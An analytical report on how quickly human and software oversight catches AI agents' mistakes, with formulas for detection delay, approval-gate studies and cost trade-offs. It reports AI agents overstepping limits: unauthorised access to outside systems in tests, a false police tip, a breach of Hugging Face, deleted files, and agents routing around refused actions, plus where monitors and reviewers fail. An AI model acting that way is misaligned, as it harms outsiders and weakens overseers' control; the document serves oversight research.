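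Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how often users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

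The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also testing people against its own product. Still, the result is bad enough that a company shouldn't assume its approvers catch most dangerous actions. It could measure their catch probability the same way, by occasionally inserting a fake request that does nothing if someone approves it.

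### Fewer and clearer requests

Asking less often is the obvious remedy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. A person can approve a whole plan at once, as Claude Code allows. The agent can also be confined to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it may act freely, but this works only if the sandbox's boundaries are set correctly. Or software can assess each action and involve a person only when the risk is high. In May 2026, the comparison found no commercial product that did this.

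By August, Anthropic was making a similar system, auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users. A separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

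Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having an ordinary approver check the commands it let through would have raised the total to just under 90%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with harder examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice seems right only if users review those changes quite differently from the way a tester clicks through a session.

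Fewer requests may not be enough, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Requests also have to be clear, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. The same study warns that agents are designed to look for another method when someone refuses a request, so requiring approval for one method may only lead the agent to use another that nobody is checking.

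A gate on changes to suppliers' bank details avoids most of these problems, as long as the agent has no other way to change those details or to send money. It might produce one request a night, and the question of whether the supplier has really changed its account is easy to understand. The accountant can call the supplier on the number already on file instead of judging the forged invoice by its appearance.

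## How quickly later review finds a mistake

Someone who reads an agent's log the next morning doesn't have to keep up with the agent. Most of the delay in finding a mistake comes from the hours before the review starts and from the reviewer reading the mistake without recognising it.

### The average delay

Suppose a reviewer goes through all of an agent's work every $T$ hours, and each review takes $L$ hours and catches a given mistake with probability $p$. If mistakes are equally likely at any hour, a mistake waits $T/2$ hours on average for the next review, just as a failed monitor goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average. If the review catches the mistake, the reviewer reports it $L$ hours later, when the review ends.

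Each time the reviewer misses it, another $T$ hours go by. Catching a mistake takes $1/p$ reviews on average, and only the last one succeeds, so the average number of misses is $1/p - 1$, or $(1-p)/p$. The average time to detect (D) is therefore

$$\bar{D} = \frac{T}{2} + L + \frac{T(1-p)}{p}.$$

For a daily review that takes an hour and catches 60% of the mistakes in front of it,

$$\bar{D} = 12 + 1 + \frac{24 \times 0.4}{0.6} = 29 \text{ hours}.$$

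More than half of the 29-hour average comes from reviews that miss the mistake. Reading faster would save at most one hour. Reviewing twice a day would cut the average to 15 hours, and raising the catch probability to 0.9 would cut it to about 15 hours 40 minutes.

Individual delays vary a lot around the average. The first review catches 60% of mistakes, all within 25 hours, but about one mistake in sixteen gets past three reviews and takes more than three days to find.

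The first term depends on when the agent works. The invoice agent works only at night, so a typical mistake waits 6.5 hours for the accountant, not 12. But if the agent also runs on Friday night and nobody works at the weekend, that night's mistakes wait 54.5 hours on average.

### When nobody reads the log twice

The formula applies only if the reviewer rechecks old work at every review, which few people do. On Wednesday the accountant reads Tuesday night's entries but doesn't reread Monday night's, which are already marked as checked. An accountant who reads each entry only once finds 60% of the mistakes and never finds the other 40%.

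The company's records would look better than before, because mistakes that are never found have no discovery date to record. The mistakes the accountant finds take 13 hours on average, which is the sum of the formula's first two terms. Reviewing twice a day would cut the recorded average to 7 hours, but 40% of the mistakes would still go unfound. Published dwell times also leave out whatever was never found.

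A second reading helps only if the second reader notices different things. If each reading has an independent 60% chance of catching each mistake, two readings catch 84%. But if 60% of the mistakes are obvious and the other 40% look exactly like correct entries, ten readings catch the same 60% as one.

A company can roughly estimate its own catch probability by having two people read the same log separately. If the first finds 12 mistakes and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first reader's 12, the second reader caught two-thirds of the mistakes the first reader found. If the second reader also caught two-thirds of all the mistakes, the total is 15. The readers found 14 different mistakes between them, so about one is left. The estimate of 15 is probably too low, because both readers tend to miss the mistakes that are hard to see. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number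 of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

### Mistakes that announce themselves

People discover some mistakes without a review, because a test fails, a payment bounces or a customer complains. Other mistakes look like correct work, and nobody will find them without comparing the work with something else, such as the original order.

How quickly a mistake is found can depend on who loses money by it. If the invoice agent underpays a supplier by £900, the supplier will probably ask for the rest within a few weeks, but a supplier overpaid by the same amount may not notice or may keep quiet. A company that relied on complaints to find mistakes would conclude that nearly all of its agent's errors were underpayments.

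The inverted login check that Lovable's agent wrote was a mistake of both kinds, because it locked out users who had good reason to complain and let in strangers who had no reason to. Logging in once with a valid account should have revealed the problem, yet the check shipped in more than 170 applications. So a mistake that would be obvious to the first real user can still have a long D if nobody tries the product before release.

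Complaints also tend to come after the mistake has had some effect. The company can still pay the underpaid supplier the difference, but a complaint comes too late for a person whose records a stranger has already read. Automatic tests can reveal a mistake within minutes of a code change, but only if somebody thought to test for it.

### How many wrong answers people catch

The 60% used for $p$ above was only an assumption. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* comes closer to measuring $p$, in three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

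In the first, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza, 5 of 10 at the appetisers and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer. In the pizza attempt that went wrong, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the order, but the browser showed only two.

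The second study tested whether a summary would help. Participants had to decide whether the answer to each finished task was correct, using one of three summaries. They could always read the full log as well.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

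People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. But each summary came with different tasks, so harder tasks could account for some of the gap, and people made only 23 judgements of wrong answers per summary.

The third study directly compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked a checklist to the relevant lines of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the log and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. The published percentages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, so $p$ was about 0.54 in both. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had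 rejected when they used the ordinary log.

People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Across all answers, the display saved only 12 seconds per answer, which would let a reviewer check about 16 answers an hour instead of about 15. Review begins an average of 12 hours after a mistake, so either saving would hardly change how soon the mistake is found.

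More worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, than with the ordinary log, averaging 3.6. People who used the new display and caught the error averaged 4.2. A company therefore can't decide which items need a second reading by asking reviewers how sure they are.

For everyday work, 54% may well be too high. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants had been told to look for errors, whereas a reviewer of a good agent might read hundreds of correct entries before finding a mistake. Many participants also checked an answer by doing the task themselves, and several wouldn't go to that much trouble for low-stakes tasks in everyday life. But the questions were chosen because no single screenshot could settle them. An accountant who only has to compare an invoice with an order should be much more likely to notice that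 the sums differ.

### Programs that review the evidence

A program can also do the reviewing. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well AI models find the decisions a user would want to check. For the part on mistakes that look like correct work, they took software projects with detailed written requirements and made five changes to each, 500 in all. One change made a program that should accept only exactly matching answers also accept answers with a similar meaning. Every change had to break a documented behaviour while leaving the project's existing tests passing, so anyone relying on those tests would have missed it.

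Sun and colleagues also propose a way to make reviewing easier. Ordinary software, without a language model, first sorts the material into small records. For code, each record holds a condition, an operation and a result. For a log of the agent's work, it holds a demand, an action and a response. Every record keeps a link to the original lines, and the software connects related records. An AI model then compares the connected records with the requirements and flags items for the user to check.

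Eight models read the sorted records and were each scored on three measures of how well they identified and located the silent changes. Of the 24 scores, 23 were higher than when the same model read the original material directly, and one was unchanged. Scores still varied widely between models, with GLM-5.3 scoring between 0.61 and 0.71 out of 1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 0.16 and 0.41.

Another part of the test uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models received only the part of each session before the objection and had to pick out the decision that caused it. None scored above 0.61 on any measure, with or without the sorted records. Predicting an objection is harder than spotting a broken requirement, since users don't write down everything they care about.

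These scores suggest that AI reviewers also miss a lot of silent mistakes, though the scores aren't catch probabilities and newer models would probably do better. An AI reviewer can check the log every hour, which makes $T$ very small. But a model that rereads the same log will probably miss the same things, so hourly reviews would find the obvious mistakes sooner and still miss many of the others.

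### Incidents that waited months

The formula also assumes that somebody reviews the work on schedule. In 2026, Anthropic published dates for several incidents involving its own models. These dates give some idea of D when nobody is looking for a particular kind of mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic started searching its records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. D was therefore about three months for the earliest incident, and the review took only about a day of that. For the rest of the time, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had searched for this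 problem.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not already detected the activity. Members of Congress later called the three-month delay troubling in a letter from Rep. Casar's office.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July search missed a set of transcripts, which the company identified in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so D was about seven months. More careful reading in July would not have helped, because the search never reached the relevant transcripts. A realistic catch probability therefore has to include coverage. A review that covers 90% of the work and recognises 60% of the mistakes in it catches 54% overall.

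Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence about incidents involving the internet, but the first scan would have missed a mistake that left no signs of internet access.

The search was possible only because Anthropic still had the old transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, as many companies do with security logs, the transcript of the January incident would have been gone long before August.

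### Samples and live blocking

Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time. For most, it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Sampling works well for faults that recur. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of its agent's runs and recognises 90% of the mistakes in them. It then has about a 99% chance of finding a fault that appears in 100 runs, but only a 4.5% chance of finding a mistake that happens once. Three of Anthropic's four incidents happened in a single run each, and the other happened in four runs.

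Reviewing every run promptly would have found the incidents much sooner, but might still have been too late to prevent the harm. One incident affected 15 outside systems within about an hour. By the end of August, Anthropic had added live blocking to its internal tests, which is in effect an approval gate operated by software. A program now checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

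Anthropic tested its monitors on the past incidents. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, while new monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed one. An agent's own explanation can mislead a reviewer who relies on it. The monitors' designers already knew about the incidents, so the monitors would probably do worse on an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

### A false tip to the police

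At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

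Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, so D was 72 days. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the form. The police called the delay unacceptable.

A monitor that checked only for broken instructions would have missed the mistake, because filling in a form looks like a normal way to carry out a task on a web page. The police had the tip in their records, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them.

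Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems true of the tip, because the website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. If it had gone through, a detective could have started work on it the next morning, and time to harm (H) might have been less than a day. A weekly review would have been too late, and even a daily one might have been.

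The nine days between 28 September and 7 October count as response time (R). Anthropic could stop its model without anyone's help, but only the police could find the tip and make sure nobody acted on it. When an agent's mistake reaches an outsider, R lasts at least until someone tells the outsider about the mistake.

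## Choosing a regime when both times are uncertain

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the police, while the accountant in the invoice example found the mismatched order in under ten hours. Times to harm vary at least as much. Before the agent starts work, a company can't know H, D and R for the next mistake, so it can only estimate how often D + R < H will be true.

### Why comparing averages misleads

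Suppose an agent's mistakes take 48 hours on average to do lasting harm, and somebody reviews all its work every 24 hours, instantly and without missing anything. Mistakes are equally likely at any hour, so D averages 12 hours. Harm still comes first for about 21% of mistakes, even though the average D is only a quarter of the average H.

To see why, assume that H is exponential, which means that the chance of harm in the next hour is always the same, however long the mistake has been there. The chance that a mistake has done harm within $w$ hours is then

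$$1 - e^{-w/48}.$$

Within one hour, 2% of mistakes have done harm, rising to 22% within 12 hours and 39% within 24. Half do harm within about 33 hours, but a few take much longer and raise the average to 48 hours.

A mistake made $w$ hours before the next review escapes it if harm comes within those $w$ hours. Since $w$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24, the overall chance is the average over the day:

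$$\frac{1}{24}\int_0^{24}\left(1 - e^{-w/48}\right)dw = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-0.5}}{0.5} \approx 0.21.$$

The 0.5 is the review interval divided by the average H. The exact formula for a device's unavailability has the same form, with the average time between failures in place of the average H.

The average H is of little use unless one also knows how much H varies. If every mistake took exactly 48 hours to do harm, a daily review would catch them all in time. If half took one hour and half took 95, the average would still be 48 hours, but the review would be too late for about 48% of all mistakes.

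### Late catches and missed mistakes

Let $m$ be the probability that harm comes before anyone has contained the mistake, including cases where nobody ever catches it. In the example, $m$ is 0.21, assuming that review catches every mistake and containment is instant. If containment takes two hours, $m$ rises to about 0.25.

Maintenance engineers have a version for imperfect reviews. In *delay-time analysis*, the delay time runs from the moment an inspection could first find a defect to the moment the defect causes a breakdown. Redmond (1997), in *Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance*, gives the chance of a breakdown when each inspection finds a given defect with probability $p$. With $x$ for the inspection interval divided by the average delay time, it is

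$$m = 1 - \frac{p\,(1 - e^{-x})}{x\left[1 - (1-p)\,e^{-x}\right]}.$$

Without the square bracket, the fraction is the chance that the first inspection happens before the defect does harm and catches it. Dividing by the bracket adds the later inspections, which help only if the earlier ones missed the defect and it has not yet done harm. For a daily review that catches 60% of mistakes, $m$ is about 0.38.

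Like the review-delay formula, this assumes the reviewer keeps rechecking old work. If the reviewer reads each entry only once, 40% of mistakes are never caught and $m$ is about 0.53.

### What each regime costs

Let $c$ be the cost of oversight per task, $e$ the probability that the agent makes a serious mistake, and $L$ the loss if harm comes first. The expected cost per task is

$$c + e\,m\,L.$$

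Changing the regime changes $c$ and $m$. Live supervision is therefore cheaper than review alone if

$$e\,L\,(m_{\text{review}} - m_{\text{live}}) > c_{\text{live}} - c_{\text{review}}.$$

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of tasks, and each one that does harm costs $50,000. With a perfect daily review, $m$ is 0.21. A live supervisor who stops three-quarters of the mistakes at once, leaving the rest to the review, would cut $m$ to a quarter of that, or about 0.05. The benefit is 0.02 × $50,000 × (0.21 − 0.05) = $160 per task, which would justify two hours of watching at $60 an hour but not three.

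The answer depends heavily on how good the review is:

| Daily review | m with review alone | m with live supervision added | Benefit of live supervision per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 0.21 | 0.05 | $160 |
| Catches 60% each time, rechecks old work | 0.38 | 0.09 | $280 |
| Catches 60%, reads each entry once | 0.53 | 0.13 | $400 |

These figures assume that the reviewer is as likely to catch a mistake the supervisor missed as any other mistake. If 40% of mistakes look exactly like correct work, both people will miss them. Even if the supervisor immediately stopped every other mistake, $m$ would still be 0.40, and the $400 in the last row would fall to about $130.

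Stopping three-quarters of mistakes in time is also hard for a supervisor. Physical-security engineers estimate this kind of chance with a method called EASI. As JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, describes it, EASI multiplies the chance that a sensor triggers an alarm, the chance that a guard interprets the alarm correctly and reaches the response force, and the chance that the force then arrives in time. If the three chances are equal, each must be about 91% to give 75% overall. People checking a browser agent's answers recognised only about 54% of the wrong ones, even with plenty of time.

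Under an approval gate, review matters only for mistakes the approver lets through. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Approvers with that refusal rate would cut $m$ only from 0.21 to 0.18, which is worth about $30 per task. An approver who checked each request properly and caught 90% of mistakes would make the gate worth about $190 per task.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) give the closest published formula in *The Stochastic Gap*. It adds a small amount for each decision that the agent makes alone, a larger amount for each decision that it passes to a person, and a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each error it makes alone. They test part of their framework on a multinational's purchasing records, with a simple simulated agent. The penalty doesn't depend on time, so an error that someone corrects an hour later adds as much as one that nobody finds. Replacing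 $\lambda$ with $mL$ would fix that. When they estimate reliability, they also count every decision passed to a person as correct, which the evidence on approvers contradicts.

$m$ also changes when a company adds more oversight, because approvers become less careful as requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, argues that a guard program that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can do worse than one that sends five. A company should therefore measure $m$ at the workload it plans to give its reviewers.

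Software oversight can change the calculation by changing $c$. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one safety filter from 23% to about 1%, by checking everything lightly and analysing only suspicious cases in depth. That filter looks for policy violations in a model's output, which is easier than recognising a wrong payment. But if a monitor added 1% to a task that uses $20 of computing, it would cost 20 cents. At $1,000 of expected loss per unit of $m$, it would cover that cost if it lowered $m$ by 0.0002, provided that its false alarms took up little of anyone's time.

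### What the average leaves out

When $m$ is 0.21, a mistake with a 2% probability and a $50,000 loss adds $210 to the expected cost per task, and so does a mistake with a one-in-a-million probability and a $1 billion loss. A company worth $100 million could absorb the first loss every few months, but the second would bankrupt it. The company also has reason to count only the $100 million it can lose and ignore the $900 million that others would bear, which would reduce its estimate of the second risk to $21 per task.

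The average loss can also be the same whether mistakes happen independently or together. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each do one task a night. If their mistakes are independent, an average of about four a night do harm before the perfect review, and more than ten do so on fewer than 1% of nights. If all the copies instead make the same mistake on the same night, with a 2% chance each night, the average loss is still about $213,000 a night. But no mistakes happen on 98% of nights, and on the other 2% about 213 mistakes do harm and cost over $10 million in total.

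The second case is realistic because copies of one model share its weaknesses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that relying on too few kinds of agent makes failures more correlated. Reviewers are more likely to notice a mistake that appears a thousand times, which should help with the slower cases, but they may miss every instance if the mistake looks like correct work.

Some of the losses also fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on 8 July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, so D was about 12 days. A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw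 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

OpenAI chose how closely to watch that test, and Hugging Face had no say. Including Hugging Face's losses in $L$ would make the calculation more complete, but OpenAI would still be making the choice. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when companies let AI agents take over their research, the companies take the risks but the public may suffer the consequences. They want governments to see how well the companies review their agents' work.

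### Fixed ceilings

The usual reply is to keep the average but add a limit that applies however much exceeding it would save. A company might require $m$ to be at most 5% for every task. With an average H of 48 hours, a perfect review would then have to happen every five hours. A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes and rechecks old work would have to review about every two hours. If the reviewer reads each entry only once, 40% of mistakes always get through, so no schedule meets the limit, and the company at least finds out that more frequent reviews can't fix the problem.

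But the same 5% is far too strict for a mistake that costs $40 and far too lax for one that would bankrupt the company. It also doesn't account for shared mistakes, since 5% of a thousand simultaneous mistakes is still 50 losses.

Limiting the loss works better against disasters. If no agent can spend more than $10,000 a night, nobody has to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million mistake. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because a thousand of them could otherwise lose $10 million. It works only for losses that software can count in advance, which excludes the damage from publishing customers' medical records.

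A ceiling can also vary with the stakes. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent may act alone only if it is probably within its authority, and the required probability rises, or at least never falls, as the possible harm grows. One could treat $m$ similarly by capping the expected loss per task at an amount $B$:

$$m \le \frac{B}{e\,L}.$$

With $B$ at $50 and a 2% error probability, $m$ could be as high as 50% for a $5,000 loss, 5% for $50,000 and 0.5% for $500,000. This rule is based on averages, so a company that especially fears disasters would have to lower the limit on $m$ faster than the loss grows.

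Such low ceilings are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that $m$ is below 0.5%, a company would need about 600 realistic trials with no failures. For the largest losses, taking the decision away from the agent is more sensible. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting large training runs. A company can use such a list without estimating $m$ for the agent's own review, but it needs people who will refuse a bad proposal.

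### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three factors to assess the need for live monitoring. *Stakes* are how serious a failure could be, *reversibility* is how easily someone could correct it, and *affordances* are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

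A company can apply these criteria before it has any incidents from which to estimate H or D. They also cover unexpected behaviour, such as the deletion at PocketOS, because they are based on what the agent can do and not only on its task.

The criteria and the time test can lead to different choices when serious harm comes slowly. Suppose an agent prepares salary payments on Monday for release on Friday. Partnership on AI's example tables list access to personal financial data as high-stakes and financial transactions as irreversible, so this agent would seem to need real-time monitoring. Under the time test it may not, because the company has four days to check and correct the list of payments, as long as the agent can't release them early. A careful review on Tuesday would probably catch more mistakes than watching the agent work.

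They can also disagree the other way. The tables list creating websites as low-stakes. But if an agent updating an online shop prices a $900 camera at $90, hundreds of orders could arrive within an hour, and a review the next morning would be too late to stop them. The tables are illustrations, and Partnership on AI might well rate the shop higher. Still, a company that looked only at the type of task could miss how quickly this mistake would do harm.

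In both cases the time test seems to give the better answer, but it depends on a complete list of what the agent can do. The question about affordances is a good way to find what is missing from that list. Stakes enter the expected-cost rule through $L$, and Srikumar and Nguyen are right that companies should concentrate their monitoring where $L$ is large. They say engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor.

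### Trust earned by track record

Managers usually watch new employees closely, then less closely as the employees prove reliable. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the same progression for agents. At first the agent only proposes actions and a person decides. Later it works alone between checkpoints, and eventually it acts freely within a limited set of permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls this graduated authority, under which agents that haven't yet earned trust have low spending limits and compulsory oversight.

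The best argument for this approach is that it uses evidence about the agent's error probability, $e$, which neither the time test nor the three criteria measure. If $e$ turns out to be 0.2% instead of 2%, the benefit of live supervision in the first example falls from $160 to $16 per task. Checking everything would then waste money and wear out the reviewers.

In experiments described in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable AI models reduced their checks on a proven AI partner by roughly 60–85%. After a failure, their trust in the partner recovered more slowly than it had first developed. Models that kept checking everything spent more and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

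A good record does not lengthen H, the time to harm. Suppose the invoice agent has worked for 500 nights without a serious mistake, and then receives the forged invoice. The company might trust that record and let the agent change the bank details on its own. But the thief would still move the money within 40 minutes of the transfer, so the change needs a gate under the time test. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent with a 0.6% chance of a serious mistake each night, or about two a year, would still get through 500 nights without one about 5% of the time. If nobody had sent the agent a forged invoice before, the record is no evidence of how it handles forgeries.

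Conversely, a new agent might draft training slides that nobody will use for two weeks. Under the time test, one careful review before the course begins is enough, even though the agent's lack of a record would otherwise justify close oversight.

Agents can also earn trust on the wrong tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Once a company reduces its checks, it also finds fewer of the agent's mistakes, so the agent's record improves even if its work doesn't. The company can avoid this by continuing to check a random sample of the work as thoroughly as before.

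Even an accurate record of an agent's errors isn't enough to work out how much oversight it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work for one and 29.6% for the other.

### Measuring D with planted errors and drills

Serious mistakes are rare, so a company that waits for real ones will learn D slowly. Asking reviewers how well they are doing won't help much, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's confidence stayed about the same from task to task even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

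Planting errors is quicker, as with the forged invoice that tests a monitor. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results among those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same for AI companies, with flaws planted throughout the agents' work, including parts the monitors don't cover. Each planted error must be harmless if everyone misses it.

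The planted errors need to be varied. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems combined found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A company that plants only wrong invoices would not learn whether its accountant notices a missing one. Litvak also warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble the errors in real papers.

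Some of the material should contain no planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested its checks with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes, and the checks stopped 64 of the defects. The AI models that detected the most defects as reviewers also wrongly rejected the most clean changes, although most of those objections identified real weaknesses. The test also recorded the reasons for rejection, so an unrelated objection did not count as detecting the planted defect. Of the 46 defects that the AI reviewer rejected, it rejected 44 for the right reason.

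A drill should also record when each step happens. *StepShield* (2026) shows that two detectors can differ about fourfold in how often they flag a rogue step early enough to intervene, and that ordinary accuracy scores don't show this difference. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the time from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, so a faster monitor would have saved at most that long. A person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

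Some drills should take place at bad times, such as on a Friday night or when many alerts arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts when reviewers handle 50 a week. Clearing them at that pace would take 100 weeks, though reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency.

With only a few trials, the company should plan for a worse result than it observed. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch probability is 60%, but the company can be 95% confident only that it is above 39%. For a daily review that rechecks old work, using 39% instead of 60% raises $m$ from 0.38 to 0.51. For timing, the company can reasonably plan around the slowest of 20 drills, because under the same conditions the next response has only a 1 in 21 chance of being slower. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because people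 and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

The company should apply the same caution to live supervision. If it compared a pessimistic estimate for reviewers with an optimistic one for supervisors, live supervision would look worthwhile no matter how well the reviewers did.

### Estimating H from a few mistakes

A drill can't measure H, because nobody wants to let the harm happen. Most of the evidence comes from real mistakes, but the ones that did harm are a biased sample. Redmond shows that defects which cause breakdowns between inspections have shorter delay times than defects in general, because inspections catch the slower ones before they cause a breakdown. In the example with an average H of 48 hours and a perfect daily review, the mistakes that do harm take only about 7 hours on average to do it. A company that used this average would greatly underestimate H and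 would probably pay for live supervision it didn't need.

The mistakes that reviewers caught in time also help estimate H, since each one had done no harm when it was caught. Suppose a company knows of ten mistakes. Two did harm, after 3 and 7 hours, and reviewers caught the other eight after a combined 90 hours. That makes 100 hours in which harm could have happened. If H is exponential, the best estimate of its average is 100 / 2 = 50 hours, ten times the 5-hour average of the two harmful cases alone.

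Two cases are very little evidence, so the average H could be as low as 16 hours at 95% confidence, which would raise $m$ under a perfect daily review from 0.21 to about 0.48. If none of the mistakes had done harm in those 100 hours, the lower bound would be about 33 hours. Where a known deadline or a test of the recycle bin gives a shorter H, the company should use that instead.

People who know the work can add to these records. Redmond describes a study of a canning line in which engineers estimated how long ago each defect could first have been noticed and, if it hadn't yet caused a breakdown, how much longer the repair could have waited. An agent's log often shows exactly when a defect could first have been noticed. It is worth checking that the log is complete enough for this, because Partnership on AI's report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that the software used to build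 agents doesn't consistently keep the records that monitoring needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends also recording how severe each defect was, and whether someone found it during review, before the work went into use or afterwards.

Redmond then corrects the engineers' guesses by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a company's estimates of H and D imply that 21% of mistakes will do harm before anyone contains them, but 16 of the last 40 known mistakes (40%) did. Either H is shorter than the company thought, or its reviewers are slower or less observant than it thought. The drills can show whether the reviewers are performing as expected. If they are, the company should lower its estimate of H until the model predicts 40%.

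## Delaying or undoing an agent's effects

If an agent fails the test D + R < H, the company can shorten D and R by watching it more closely. It can also lengthen H, often more cheaply, by arranging the work so that a mistake takes longer to do lasting damage. In the invoice example, an eight-hour hold on the forged payment would have let the accountant stop it during the usual morning review.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach in *GOEX*. They argue that people find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to judge its code before it runs, though they concede that for something like an audit report, checking the process may be better. Checking afterwards is safe only if the person can still do something about a bad result, so their system, GoEx, offers *undo*, which reverses an action, and *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can do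 where no undo exists. They describe the design but don't measure how often undo works. Some of the systems that followed in 2026 do have test results.

### Working on a copy

The simplest way to delay damage to files is to give the agent a copy. However long the agent works, its edits affect only the copy, and everyone else keeps using the original. When the agent finishes, software lists the differences, including deletions, and a person or program decides whether to merge them into the original or discard the copy.

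The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. If the agent had worked on a copy, the missing files would have appeared in the list of differences between the copy and the original, and the professor could have discarded the copy.

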